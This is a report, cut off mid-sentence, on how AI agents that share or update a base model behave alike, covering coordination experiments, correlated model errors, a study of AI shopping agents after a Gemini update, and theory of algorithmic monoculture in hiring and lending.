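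A player who chooses evenly at random among n options will avoid matching any given opponent with probability (n − 1)/n, whatever the opponent does. For the 26 letters of the alphabet, that is 96 percent. Two copies of a model with no randomness always give the same answer to the same prompt, which is the best possible result when a game rewards matching and the worst when it rewards differing. Real models fall between these extremes and vary widely. Copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B agreed at least 92 percent of the time in all three treatments, so the reward seemed to make little difference. Copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed 65 percent of the time in the picking treatment and 11 percent in the divergence treatment. Models that reason step by step before they answer were generally better at differing.

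The models could produce many different answers. When the researchers had each model list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, copies matched only 12 percent of the time. Telling a model that it faced an exact copy of itself made little difference on average, although it did help models that don't reason step by step give different answers from their copies.

The team also tried to make the copies less alike, first by changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. At the lowest temperature, agreement rose in all three treatments. At the highest, it fell somewhat, but the drop was too small to rule out chance, and people were still better at differing. The team then gave each copy a persona, telling it that it was acting for a person of a certain age, sex, occupation, education and ethnicity. This brought the copies' answers closer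 to those of the human participants, but they still matched much too often when differing was rewarded. Mixing different models cut unwanted matches from 27 to 9 percent. Adding personas to the mixed models did not help them differ any further and made it harder for them to match on purpose.

These rates are probably higher than those among real agents, since most of the copies received identical prompts and none had private information. Freight agents looking for an uncrowded route have more information to guide their choice than a model that must name a letter. Still, the experiment suggests a risk in markets where participants do better by spreading out. If copies fail to spread out even when told that this is the goal, owners can't count on their agents to avoid a crowd by themselves.

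### Different models with the same mistakes

Agents on different base models can also be alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models and is the source of the 60 percent figure that Gradient Institute cites. That figure comes from a Stanford leaderboard on which 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions. On a second leaderboard, from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When two models there were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random guessing. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong because two good models will agree on most of the others simply by being right.

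They then estimated what makes two models more likely to agree on their errors. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, two models from the same developer agreed 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs of similar size and accuracy. A shared architecture, the basic design of the network, added 7.6 points. On Stanford's leaderboard, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 14 points more often than two average models. That same difference in accuracy added only about 5 points on Hugging Face's leaderboard. Hugging Face's list includes many adaptations of other people's open models, which may be why shared origins matter more there.

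Models from different developers can also have a hidden connection. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two. A firm that uses two providers for safety may not know whether their models are independent. The results fit the component sharing hypothesis, which Rishi Bommasani and colleagues had studied earlier, but they also show that models with no known shared component can be very similar.

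In Kim and colleagues' third test, 20 models rated how well resumes fitted job descriptions, and the effect of a shared developer was too small to distinguish from zero. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) likewise found no significant effect of a shared provider among seven models that made trading decisions, though more capable models acted more alike. Seven models make only 21 pairs, compared with more than 60,000 from Hugging Face's leaderboard. An effect of a few points would be easy to miss in so small a sample, so the trading result doesn't contradict the leaderboard result.

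Both studies compare different models, not copies of the same model. Two models from one company may differ in size, age and training data, while two agents on the same version use the same weights. Begin and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.68 between copies and 0.40 between different models. Running on the same model can therefore make two agents behave much more alike, even if coming from the same company has little effect.

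### What makes copies diverge

Copies can answer the same prompt differently because a language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and then usually draws one at random. Raising the temperature makes the draw more random. When Begin and colleagues raised it from 0.3 to 1.0, the correlation between copies' errors fell from 0.85 to 0.54 with almost no loss of accuracy. At 1.5 the correlation fell to 0.21, but the answers became noticeably worse.

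A lower correlation doesn't necessarily mean a lower variance floor. Suppose each agent's order consists of a part shared with all the others, with variance 0.3, and a private part with variance 0.7. Then σ² is 1, ρ is 0.3 and the floor, ρσ², is 0.3. If extra randomness raises the private variance to 1.7, σ² becomes 2 and the correlation drops to 0.15, but the floor is still 0.3. Randomness lowers the floor only if it also weakens the shared part. This happens in Begin and colleagues' experiment, where a copy that chooses more randomly between true and false relies less on the model's most likely answer. But an owner who only adds noise to the size of each order doesn't reduce the floor or the common shift when the model changes.

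Giving agents different prompts can make their behavior less correlated. When Begin and colleagues gave ten copies different roles, such as skeptic or domain expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 and accuracy held up. Trivial differences in a prompt also have some effect. In Vasilyev's study, two runs of a Claude or Gemini model with identical prompts differed by 0.3 to 0.4 points on a scale from −5 to 5. Scores from consecutive days differed by a further 0.1 to 0.2 points, most likely because the policies were in a new order. Conversely, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a stress test in which shared prompts concentrated the actions of trading agents. Owners who take their prompts from the same template or software supplier therefore lose some of the variety they would get by writing their own.

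Agents that share an update can change their behavior at different times because their private data differ. Suppose an update makes bakeries' agents reorder flour when the bin is 30 percent full instead of 20. On the first morning, only bakeries with bins between 20 and 30 percent full order early, perhaps one in ten. The rest order early on later days, as their bins run down, so the wholesaler sees a modest rise in orders for a week or two instead of a sudden jump. If all the bakeries had received a delivery on the same day, their bins would be about equally full and most of the early orders would arrive together.

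Tools can make agents behave less alike if they give each agent private data, such as its owner's sales records, or more alike if many agents consult the same weather service or search engine. Memory probably makes agents less alike the longer they run, because each one accumulates a record of its own suppliers and past mistakes. Memory may also delay the effects of a model update. An agent with a record of always buying from a certain mill on Thursdays may keep doing so under a new model, at least until the mill raises its price. Experiments on copies of the same model have mostly left out private data, tools and long memories, so nobody knows how much of the similarity measured in the laboratory remains among agents that have worked for different owners for a year.

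## How much behavior changes between model versions

Even if agents are very similar, an update won't disturb a market unless it changes what they do. Researchers began measuring such changes only recently. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that the behavior of the same service could change considerably within months. They mostly used test questions, but a supplier would want to know what the agents buy. The most direct evidence on purchases comes from a study of AI shoppers during which Google happened to replace one of the models.

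### A store with eight products

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online store with eight Amazon listings for each of eight kinds of product, including office lamps, toilet paper and washing machines. In each trial, they showed an agent a picture of a page with eight listings of one kind, in two rows of four. They told the agent that the customer had no particular requirements and asked it to buy one product that would work well for a typical person.

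The researchers shuffled the products before every trial, so each product appeared about equally often in every position. Position therefore has almost no effect on a product's market share in this store, which is the percentage of trials in which the agent chose it.

To measure the effect of position separately, they fitted a conditional logit model, a standard tool for explaining choices among several options. It gives product j a score, Uⱼ, by adding a number for its row, a number for its column and a number for the product itself. The probability that the agent chooses product j is then

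P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / [exp(U₁) + exp(U₂) + … + exp(U₈)].

The numbers that make up the score are called coefficients, and the fitting procedure finds the ones that best match the recorded choices. If the top row has coefficient β, the odds that the agent will choose a product there over an identical one directly below it are exp(β) to 1. A coefficient of zero means even odds, and 0.69 means about 2 to 1.

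### What changed when Google replaced the model

The early trials used Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview. While Allouah and colleagues were writing their paper, Google deprecated the Preview and replaced it with the official release, so owners who pinned their agents to the Preview could only have delayed the switch. The researchers then repeated some of the trials with the official release. They kept the catalog and all the product details fixed, and again randomized only the positions.

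The best-selling office lamp changed from Torchstar's to Sunmory's, and the best-selling toilet paper from Cottonelle to Angel Soft. Fitbit's Versa watch lost 25.1 percent of market share, Kenmore's washing machine 25.6 percent and Mroco's mousepad 16.5 percent. These are most likely percentage points, because the paper reports another mousepad's gain of 21.8 both as a percentage and in percentage points. If so, about one in four watch choices moved from the Versa to another watch. Allouah and colleagues chose these products as examples of large swings, so most products presumably had smaller shifts.

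Chance is unlikely to explain these swings. The position estimates are based on about 1,000 choices per category for the Preview and about 500 for the official release. If the market shares come from similar numbers of choices, random variation would rarely move a share by more than 5 or 6 percentage points.

The effect of position changed too. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the coefficients, assuming all eight products are identical. If position didn't matter, each position would then get 12.5 percent of the choices.

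| | Preview | Official release |
|---|---|---|
| **Top-row coefficient** | −0.071 | 0.586 |
| **Odds of top over bottom** | 0.93 to 1 | 1.80 to 1 |
| **Choices going to the top row** | 48% | 64% |
| **Choices going to the top left corner** | 9% | 16% |
| **Choices going to the bottom right corner** | 16% | 10% |

The Preview slightly favored products in the bottom row, and the updated version clearly favored those in the top row. Allouah and colleagues describe this as an inversion, and the bias did reverse direction, but the update is better described as giving a nearly indifferent model a clear preference. Column preferences changed less, and both versions chose products in the second column least often.

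The new preference for the top row can't explain the new best-sellers, because shuffling gave every product the same mix of positions. The official release must also have changed which products the model tended to pick, regardless of position. In a real store, where a listing may stay in the same place on the page for days, both changes would affect its sales.

These swings are about as large as some differences between companies' models. Claude Sonnet 4 chose Fitbit's Inspire watch in 45 percent of trials, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose it in about 25 percent. Google's update therefore affected the seller of the Versa about as much as if all of its Gemini buyers had switched to a rival provider. Yet in slides about the study, Allouah and colleagues call the update a minor version change. However, owners can tell from the word "preview" that a model is provisional, and businesses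 that need stable behavior may avoid such models.

### What a seller would notice

Suppose a store has 1,000 customers a day who buy lamps through agents, and 35 percent of them buy a particular lamp, whichever model their agents use. The provider of the model behind 40 percent of the agents updates it overnight, and the lamp's share among those agents falls by 25 points, from 35 to 10 percent. The change in the lamp's total share is

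0.40 × (−25 points) = −10 points.

The seller sold 350 lamps yesterday and sells 250 today. If customers' choices are otherwise independent, daily sales typically vary by only about 15, so the drop is obvious on the first day. The seller has lost more than a quarter of its sales, although 60 percent of the agents are behaving exactly as before. Its rivals have 100 unexpected orders to fill, and some may run out of stock. The customers probably don't notice the change, because they each still get a good lamp, which is what they asked for.

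Sellers also risk losing the benefit of changes they made to suit the old version. In another experiment, Allouah and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite the title of one product in each category to appeal to AI buyers. Market share rose by an average of 2.7 points among Claude Sonnet 4 agents, 5.6 among GPT-4.1 agents and 4.8 among Gemini 2.5 Flash agents, though three-quarters of the new titles had no significant effect. A mousepad from the brand Aothia gained 21.8 points among GPT-4.1 agents, whose past purchases had guided the new title. The same title gained 5.3 points among Claude agents and 2.0 among Gemini agents, though the Gemini gain could be due to chance. The experiment doesn't show whether such gains survive an update, but a title that works for one model and barely works for another could easily fail with a replacement model.

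### Changes under an unchanged name

The researchers also checked whether a model's behavior changes while its name stays the same. They ran one set of trials in early August 2025 and repeated it in late September with the same prompt. The trials randomly varied prices, ratings, review counts and badges, and the logit model included all of them. Its coefficients therefore aren't comparable with those for the Gemini update, which came from a simpler statistical model.

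| Top-row coefficient | Early August | Late September |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 1.224 | 1.250 |
| **GPT-4.1** | 1.045 | 1.076 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 0.344 | 0.659 |

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 showed no statistically significant drift. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the odds of choosing a product in the top row over an identical one below it rose from 1.41 to 1.93, far more than chance would explain. Its preference for the one listing with the store's "Overall Pick" badge probably grew stronger too, with the odds in favor of that product rising from 6.7 to 8.9.

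Allouah and colleagues don't explain the drift. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark for AI negotiators, lists Gemini 2.5 Flash under an undated name, "gemini-2.5-flash", and GPT-4.1 under a dated one. If the shopping agents used the same names, Google could have switched the Gemini agents to a newer version between August and September. A change in Google's serving software could also have caused the drift. Vasilyev also found drift under one name, when Claude Opus 5 became more neutral for five days. A seller that checks its listings only when a provider announces a new version would miss such changes.

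### Improvements that move demand

The study also gave the agents choices with one correct answer. In one test, all eight listings were identical except that one was 1 percent cheaper. In another, one listing was rated 0.1 higher than the rest. An agent failed if it chose any other listing, so an agent choosing at random would fail 87.5 percent of the time.

| Failure rate | One listing 1% cheaper | One rating 0.1 higher |
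|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 3.5** | 63.7% | 57.3% |
| **Claude Sonnet 3.7** | 21.0% | 6.7% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 0.5% | 28.7% |
| **GPT-4o** | 25.8% | 71.7% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 9.3% | 15.1% |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Newer versions usually did better, but Claude Sonnet 4 missed the higher rating about four times as often as its predecessor. The agents' explanations showed that some had not noticed the difference, while others had dismissed a lower price as a display error or preferred the "standard" price.

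An improvement in a model can shift demand more than a change in its taste does. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 was shopping, the seller with the 1 percent discount got 36 percent of the sales. With Claude Sonnet 4 it got 99.5 percent, leaving almost nothing for the other seven sellers. This is good for customers, but a seller who could safely charge 1 percent more before the update would have to match the lowest price after it. This kind of shift has a limit, because an agent that nearly always finds the cheapest of several identical products can hardly get any better at it. Taste in lamps has no correct answer, so it could change again with every update.

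Other research on economic choices also finds differences between versions. According to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), Chen, Liu, Shan and Zhong found in 2023 that successive generations of GPT came closer to textbook standards of economic rationality. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) had AI sellers bid for 24 customers over many rounds, and in round 30 changed what the customers wanted. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 treated its first loss after the change as an anomaly and did not consider until round 33 that a customer's preferences might have changed, which made it two to three rounds slower than Opus 4.6. An update like this changes how quickly agents react to new information, and an owner who tested the new version only in stable conditions might not notice.

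*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) tested models in centipede games, in which two players alternate between turns, and on each turn a player either takes a share of the money and ends the game or passes the decision to the other player. Even models from the same family behaved differently, and the choice of model affected behavior more than the version of the game or the wording of the prompt. But this comparison may understate how much prompts can affect behavior, because the prompts differed only in how much they revealed about the experiment.

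### How far instructions protect an agent

The shopping study suggests that some instructions have a strong effect and others have little. When Allouah and colleagues told the agents not to be influenced by position, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant change in their position effects. Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for the top row became weaker but didn't disappear.

Adding to the prompt that the customer was price sensitive had a much greater effect. In the September trials, Gemini 2.5 Flash favored a product that was 10 percent cheaper than an otherwise identical one by odds of 1.23 to 1 under the original prompt and 2 to 1 under the new one. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 also became far more sensitive to price, and the "Overall Pick" badge lost almost all its influence on them. Owners can therefore change what an agent prioritizes by stating what the customer wants, even though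 they can't easily remove a bias with instructions.

The prompt in the store left nearly every choice to the model, and *What Prompts Don't Say* suggests that such choices are the most likely to change with an update. Swings of 25 points are therefore probably near the upper end of what sellers would see if most customers gave detailed instructions, but a more realistic estimate if most just ask for a good lamp.

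### What the store leaves out

Each agent in the store chose alone, and its choice had no effect on what the next agent saw. No product sold out, and no agent had a reason to buy what others were buying, so the study can't show whether an update would disrupt a pattern that depends on agents' expectations of each other. It also can't show a fall in total demand, because every agent had to buy one product. In a real market, agents using a more cautious version might advise their customers to wait, and then every seller could lose sales at once.

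The agents also didn't read product reviews, go back and forth between listings to compare them, or look at a second page, and they had no information about a customer's past purchases. Allouah and colleagues left out models that reason step by step because those models respond more slowly. Agents that have a purchase history or spend longer on each choice might change less with an update, but the experiment didn't test this.

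The most important omission for a market is sellers' response to the update. At the price sensitivity estimated for Gemini 2.5 Flash under the original prompt, the seller in the lamp example would have to cut its price by about half to regain its old share among the affected agents, even if its rivals did nothing. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) uses a theoretical model to show how sellers' prices might adjust when an AI shopping agent arrives. For one pair of sellers, the agent lowers one seller's price and profit, while the other's price may rise or fall. The model compares markets with and without an agent, so it is only a rough guide to what happens when the agent changes.

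Real stores could also make the initial shift larger. All the agents in the shopping study favored products with more reviews or an "Overall Pick" badge. MIT Media Lab found, in a separate web store, that ratings and psychological nudges substantially affected agents' choices. Allouah and colleagues assigned the badges at random, but a real store might give them to its best-sellers. If an update made Sunmory's lamp the best-seller, the lamp would collect reviews faster and might take the badge from Torchstar's. Agents on other companies' models would then begin to favor it too, even without an update.

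## When many firms judge people with the same model

An update that reduces a lamp maker's sales does little harm to its customers. But when firms use a model to rank job applicants or approve loans, they are judging people instead of products. The theory of algorithmic monoculture is most developed for these decisions. Most of this research compares firms that share a model with firms that don't, and keeps the model fixed, so it is evidence about similar judgments and how markets respond to them. Only one of these studies also followed systems through updates.

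### A better ranking that makes hiring worse

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring model, two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each firm uses either its own staff's ranking or a more accurate one from a shared algorithm, and hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. The staff at the two firms make independent errors, while the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking, errors included.

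The result depends on how rankings go wrong. In the Mallows model, one of those that Kleinberg and Raghavan analyze, the probability of a ranking is

P(ranking) = φ^(−d) / Z,

where d is the number of pairs of candidates in the wrong order, φ is a number above 1 that measures accuracy, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose Ann is worth $1,000 a month to either firm after wages, Ben is worth nothing, and Cal costs the firm $1,000. The firms don't know this. Let φ be 2 for rankings by the firms' own staff, so that each pair in the wrong order halves a ranking's probability. The probability is then 8/21 for the correct order, 4/21 for each ranking with one pair wrong, 2/21 for each with two pairs wrong, and 1/21 for the fully reversed order. Let φ be 2.15 for the algorithm's rankings.

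If both firms rely on their staff, the first to hire gets Ann with probability 4/7, Ben with probability 2/7 and Cal with probability 1/7, and gains $429 on average. The second firm's staff then choose between the remaining two people. If Ann is gone, they pick Ben over Cal two times in three, and the firm loses $333 on average. The firm gains $524 on average if Ben is gone and $667 if Cal is gone. Weighted by how likely each case is, the second firm's average gain is $54, which brings the total for the two firms to $483.

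If both firms use the algorithm, the first hire is worth $466, because the algorithm puts Ann on top more often. The second firm hires the runner-up on the same list. Ann and Cal are equally likely to be second, so this hire is worth nothing on average, and the total is only $466. The first firm gains about $37 from the better ranking, but the second loses the $54 it would have gained from a fresh look at the remaining candidates.

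Each firm would still choose the algorithm. The table shows a firm's average gain, given that it is equally likely to hire first or second.

| | Rival uses its staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses its staff** | $241 | $230 |
| **Firm uses the algorithm** | $272 | $233 |

Each firm earns more with the algorithm, whatever its rival does, so both use it and end up with $233 instead of the $241 they could have had. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower. The outcome is an equilibrium, and the firms can do better only if both go back to their staff together.

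The algorithm does harm only when its φ is between about 2.14 and 2.22. Below that range, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better to keep its own staff, and above it, the algorithm is so accurate that the total rises. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the Mallows model always has such a range, however accurate the firms' own judgment and whatever the candidates are worth. In the Plackett-Luce model, another standard description of noisy rankings, sharing a ranking makes no difference. With 15 candidates and certain other kinds of error, a firm can even do better by using the same ranking as its rival.

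The calculated losses are mostly small. In one case with three candidates, welfare is about 4 percent lower with the algorithm. With four candidates and three firms, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. Percentages can mislead because they depend on what the candidates are worth to begin with. The firms in the example lose 3.5 percent, but if every candidate were worth $1,000 more, the same $17 loss would be 0.7 percent.

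### How often every system fails the same person

Kleinberg and Raghavan count the loss to the firms. For the people they judge, the worst result is to fail everywhere, and Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a way to measure how much more often this happens than chance would explain. If k systems have failure rates f₁ to f_k, their measure of outcome homogenization is

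H = (share of people whom all k systems fail) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × f_k).

The denominator is the share we would expect if the systems failed independently. A value of 1 means shared failures are as common as independence would predict, and a higher value means the systems fail the same people more often than that.

Figures from Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, provide a case to compute. Three commercial speech-recognition systems each classified 2,000 recordings of spoken digits. Microsoft's system got 21.7 percent wrong, IBM's 25.9 percent and Google's 47.2 percent. If their errors were independent, all three would fail on

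0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472 = 0.0265,

or 53 recordings. They actually failed together on 12.9 percent, or 258 recordings, so H is 0.129/0.0265, about 4.9.

A high H doesn't prove that the systems share a component, since some recordings may be hard for any system. Toups and colleagues found that difficulty could explain the shared failures across all their data only if about a quarter of the items were around 3.5 times as hard as average, which they consider extreme. H is also hard to compare between accurate and inaccurate systems. The three systems can't all fail together more often than the most accurate one fails, so H can't exceed 8.2 for the spoken digits, but it could reach 10,000 for three systems that each fail 1 percent of the time.

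As more firms are added, the rate of shared failure expected if they failed independently falls toward zero. But if all the firms use the same model in the same way, the observed rate doesn't change, just as adding agents doesn't remove the variance floor.

### Tests of shared data and shared base models

Bommasani and colleagues first tested the component sharing hypothesis by varying whether models shared training data. Using German credit records and US census records, they trained a separate model for each of several tasks, such as predicting whether a person has a job or health insurance. The models learned either from the same people's records or from those of different people drawn from the same population. Models trained on the same people's records generally failed the same individuals more often, although error rates were nearly identical in both conditions. The difference in shared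 failures shrank as the training sets grew.

In the census data, the measure was close to 1 for racial groups and hardly changed, but it was clearly higher for individuals. An audit that compares only average results by race could therefore miss people whom every model fails.

The second set of tests concerned shared base models. For images, the researchers built models for two tasks, detecting earrings and detecting necklaces in photographs of celebrities. They trained some models from scratch and fine-tuned others from CLIP, a base model for images. For the rest, they used probing, which leaves CLIP unchanged and trains only a simple classifier on its output. The hypothesis predicts the most shared failures with probing, fewer with fine-tuning and the fewest with training from scratch.

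Instead, the models trained from scratch were the most homogeneous. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that these models picked up quirks of the celebrity photographs, their only training data, and that CLIP's much larger training set protected the others. If so, the experiment didn't compare sharing with not sharing, because the models without a common base model still shared all their training photographs. Probing did produce more shared failures than fine-tuning, as predicted.

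For text, they adapted the base model RoBERTa to four tasks, including sorting news articles and detecting hate speech. These datasets had no people in common, so the researchers could measure only whether the models' failures fell on the same gender. Probing again produced the most homogeneous results. Light fine-tuning that left 99.92 percent of the model's weights unchanged gave about the same results as full fine-tuning, which can change all of them. The share of weights two systems have in common is therefore a poor guide to how similar their failures will be.

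Most owners of AI agents write a prompt and leave the base model unchanged, which resembles probing more than fine-tuning. The tests suggest that such agents would be more homogeneous than agents with fine-tuned base models. But CLIP and RoBERTa are far smaller than the models behind today's agents, and a detailed prompt can change an agent's behavior more than a simple classifier could.

### What improvements did to shared failures

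Toups and colleagues studied nine commercial systems from companies such as Amazon, Google and Baidu, using 11 datasets of text, speech and faces. On every dataset, the three systems tested on it all failed together more often than independent errors would explain. The systems belonged to competing companies, so this isn't evidence about one shared base model. In *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, Toups said that the team knew nothing about the underlying models or training data. They couldn't tell whether the systems shared a component.

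The data covered 2020 to 2022, so the researchers could also see what happened when a company improved its system. They looked at every case in which accuracy rose by at least half a percentage point in a year. On average, 27 percent of the errors a system could have corrected were on items that both rivals also got wrong, but such items made up only 10 percent of the errors it did correct. Most corrections were on items that at least one rival already got right.

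Amazon's system for judging whether a text is positive or negative shows how this can happen. On one dataset of 12,000 texts, it misjudged about 300 fewer in 2021 than in 2020, a drop of 2.5 percentage points in its error rate. It got 78 texts right that all three systems had misjudged, but it began to misjudge 78 others that its two rivals also got wrong, so the number of shared failures stayed the same. Neither its accuracy nor the number of shared failures would have shown a customer that the update had replaced one set of 78 shared failures with another.

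Human judgments can be at least as homogeneous as those of models. Toups and colleagues compared two medical models with two dermatologists on 656 pictures of skin lesions. Both pairs were right together or wrong together more often than they would have been if their errors were independent, and the excess was larger for the dermatologists. But the models both failed 8.2 percentage points more often than expected on the darkest skin and 1.5 points less often on the lightest, while the dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone. Replacing people with a shared model may therefore change who is misjudged everywhere without making such misjudgments more common.

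### When the number of places is fixed

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) shows that whether a shared model leaves more people rejected by every firm depends on what firms do when they have places left to fill. Suppose, for simplicity, that 1,000 people apply to five firms, scores are random, and each firm accepts the top half. With one shared score, all five firms reject the same 500 people. When each firm scores independently, an applicant has a 1/2 chance of rejection at each one, so only about 31 people (1,000 × (1/2)⁵) are rejected by all five.

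But if each firm has 100 places, the five can't take the other 969. With independent scores, they would have to raise the bar until only about 13 percent of applicants cleared it at each firm. About half the applicants would then clear at least one bar, since 1 − 0.87⁵ is roughly 0.5, and 500 would get places. With a shared score, the firms can fill the same 500 places by accepting the top half. The number of people left without a place is the same because the firms set a lower bar when they share a score. Peng and Garg prove this for a market with any number of firms, in which applicants differ in true ability and prefer different firms.

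In Peng and Garg's model, monoculture does change who gets the places. One error in a shared score can shut out a strong applicant everywhere. If many firms score applicants independently and very large errors are rare enough, a strong applicant will almost certainly impress at least one firm, and as the number of firms grows, only the best applicants get places. Monoculture is therefore worse for the firms. It has a clear advantage for applicants, because anyone who passes the shared bar passes it everywhere and can go to their first choice. Peng and Garg add that their results don't address the concern that monoculture could spread a racial or social bias.

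Hedden and Raghavan reach the same conclusion for firms that hire in sequence. A candidate rejected by one firm can still be hired by another, because under a shared ranking the first firm's runner-up is the second firm's top remaining candidate. If two firms each hire one of three candidates and every ranking is equally likely, a given candidate goes unhired in 2 of the 6 possible shared rankings. With separate rankings, the candidate goes unhired in 12 of 36 combinations, which is also one in three.

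Hedden and Raghavan also argue that critics focus on the wrong outcome. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, who would prefer firms to randomize some screening decisions, worries about people whose applications no human reads. Hedden and Raghavan reply that having an application read is usually worth little to someone who doesn't get the job, though they grant that an interview can provide practice and encouragement.

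So the disagreement is largely about which assumption fits. Hedden and Raghavan's argument assumes a roughly fixed number of places, which they consider realistic for jobs, colleges and, to a first approximation, loans. The argument that more people will fail everywhere assumes a fixed threshold. Fraud checks on payments come close to having one, since a bank has no quota of payments to let through. Speech recognition has no quota either, because every system could in principle understand everyone, so the fixed-places argument doesn't apply to the shared failures that Toups and colleagues found. Lending is probably somewhere between the two. A lender has limited funds, but if it approves everyone above a certain score, it will lend less when scores fall.

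### A limit on the loss

In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) study how much the firms can lose. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper.) They extend the hiring model to any number of firms and rankings, some shared and some private. The price of anarchy is the best total welfare the firms could reach divided by their total welfare in the worst equilibrium. They prove that it is at most 2, so the firms get at least half of the best possible total in any equilibrium.

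The proof starts with the people the firms would hire if they chose their rankings in the best possible way. If earlier firms in the equilibrium take at least half the value of these people before their best-case employers choose, the equilibrium total includes that half. Otherwise, more than half the value is still available, and the amounts each firm could expect to get by switching alone to its best-case ranking add up to at least that much. No firm gains by switching alone from an equilibrium, so the equilibrium total must be at least as large.

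No smaller limit would hold in general. For example, many firms might hire from a huge pool in which only two candidates have any value, and their values are almost equal. One shared ranking method always puts the better of the two first and everyone else in random order. Another always puts both near the top. If all the firms use the first method, they will almost certainly hire only one of the two, and no firm can do better by switching alone.

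The limit applies only when no candidate has a negative value, so it doesn't cover Ann, Ben and Cal. Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan show that with negative values, monoculture can turn a positive total into a negative one. The limit also requires that a ranking be at least as likely to put any two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one, and a biased ranking may not meet this condition. If the right order is only half as likely as the wrong one, the limit rises from 2 to 5. With arbitrary rankings, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

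Hedden and Raghavan find the limit reassuring because it means that firms will look for independent information when doing so benefits them. They also point out that a shared algorithm can combine many separate judgments. In their simulations, the combined algorithm chose better candidates than separate algorithms did, though they doubt that building one would always be practical. Both replies concern firms that have had time to choose their methods. Just after an update, firms are still using a ranking that they chose for its old behavior, and the limit doesn't apply if some of them would now do better to stop using it.

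### What an update adds

An update's effect on people also depends on whether firms accept everyone who reaches a fixed score or fill a fixed number of places. Suppose ten lenders use the same model to score borrowers from 0 to 100, and each approves everyone who scores at least 60. An update lowers all scores by 5 points. All ten lenders now reject borrowers who would have scored between 60 and 64, although nobody's ranking has changed. If ten employers used the scores only to rank applicants for a fixed number of vacancies, the same drop would not change who was hired.

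An update that changes the order of applicants does matter when the number of jobs is fixed. If firms hire from one shared ranking, a change in who is at the bottom always changes who goes without a job, but with separate rankings it may not. In an example from Hedden and Raghavan, one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A, so the firms hire A and C. If both firms reverse their rankings, they still hire A and C, and B still has no job. Hedden and Raghavan discuss candidates whose records change from year to year, but the same reasoning applies when a new version of the model ranks the same candidates differently.

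Such a change could be hard for any one firm to see. Suppose ten lenders share a model and approve the same 500 of 1,000 applicants, and an update turns 25 approvals into refusals and 25 refusals into approvals. Every lender still approves half, but 25 people have gone from approval everywhere to refusal everywhere. If the lenders instead used ten independent models, each approving half, and only one changed in this way, a newly refused applicant would be refused everywhere only if the other nine lenders had also refused them. The expected number of such people is 25 × (1/2)⁹, or about 0.05.

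The claim that one provider's update would change whom every employer or lender refuses on the same day is an inference. The closest measurement is the exchange of 78 texts after Amazon's update, but it involved texts rather than people, only one of the three systems compared had changed, and the snapshots were a year apart. A sudden change is most plausible where a model reassesses everyone at once, such as when banks review existing accounts. In hiring, the effect would appear over weeks as vacancies open. Firms that stay on the old version would also give applicants a second opinion for a while.

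An update would help some people. Someone whom the old version misjudged had no other firm to try, so the new version may be their first real chance in years. Others would lose an advantage they had worked for. Hedden and Raghavan describe a model in which applicants gain most from gaming an evaluation, which means raising their score without becoming better at the job, when there is only one evaluation to game. An applicant who has tailored a resume to a shared model could lose that advantage at every firm when the model changes, and would have difficulty finding out why, since every firm using the new version would give the same answer.

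## When a simultaneous change breaks a coordination equilibrium

In many dealings, the best action depends on how many others choose it, as it does for drivers choosing a side of the road. In a Nash equilibrium, no participant gains by switching alone, but an update to a shared base model can make thousands of agents switch together. The equilibrium survives if the share that switches stays below the tipping threshold, above which the others do better by switching too.

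### Stricter tests than Nash's

Game theorists often study this problem with the stag hunt, named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which hunters need each other to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. Suppose the purchasing agents of 100 shops meet in random pairs every day. An agent can cooperate by joining a bulk order, which goes through only if its partner joins too, or play safe by ordering alone. The table shows how many dollars the agent saves.

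| | Partner cooperates | Partner plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 4 | 0 |
| **Agent plays safe** | 3 | 3 |

If a share q of the possible partners cooperate, cooperating saves 4q dollars on average. It is therefore at least as good as playing safe only if

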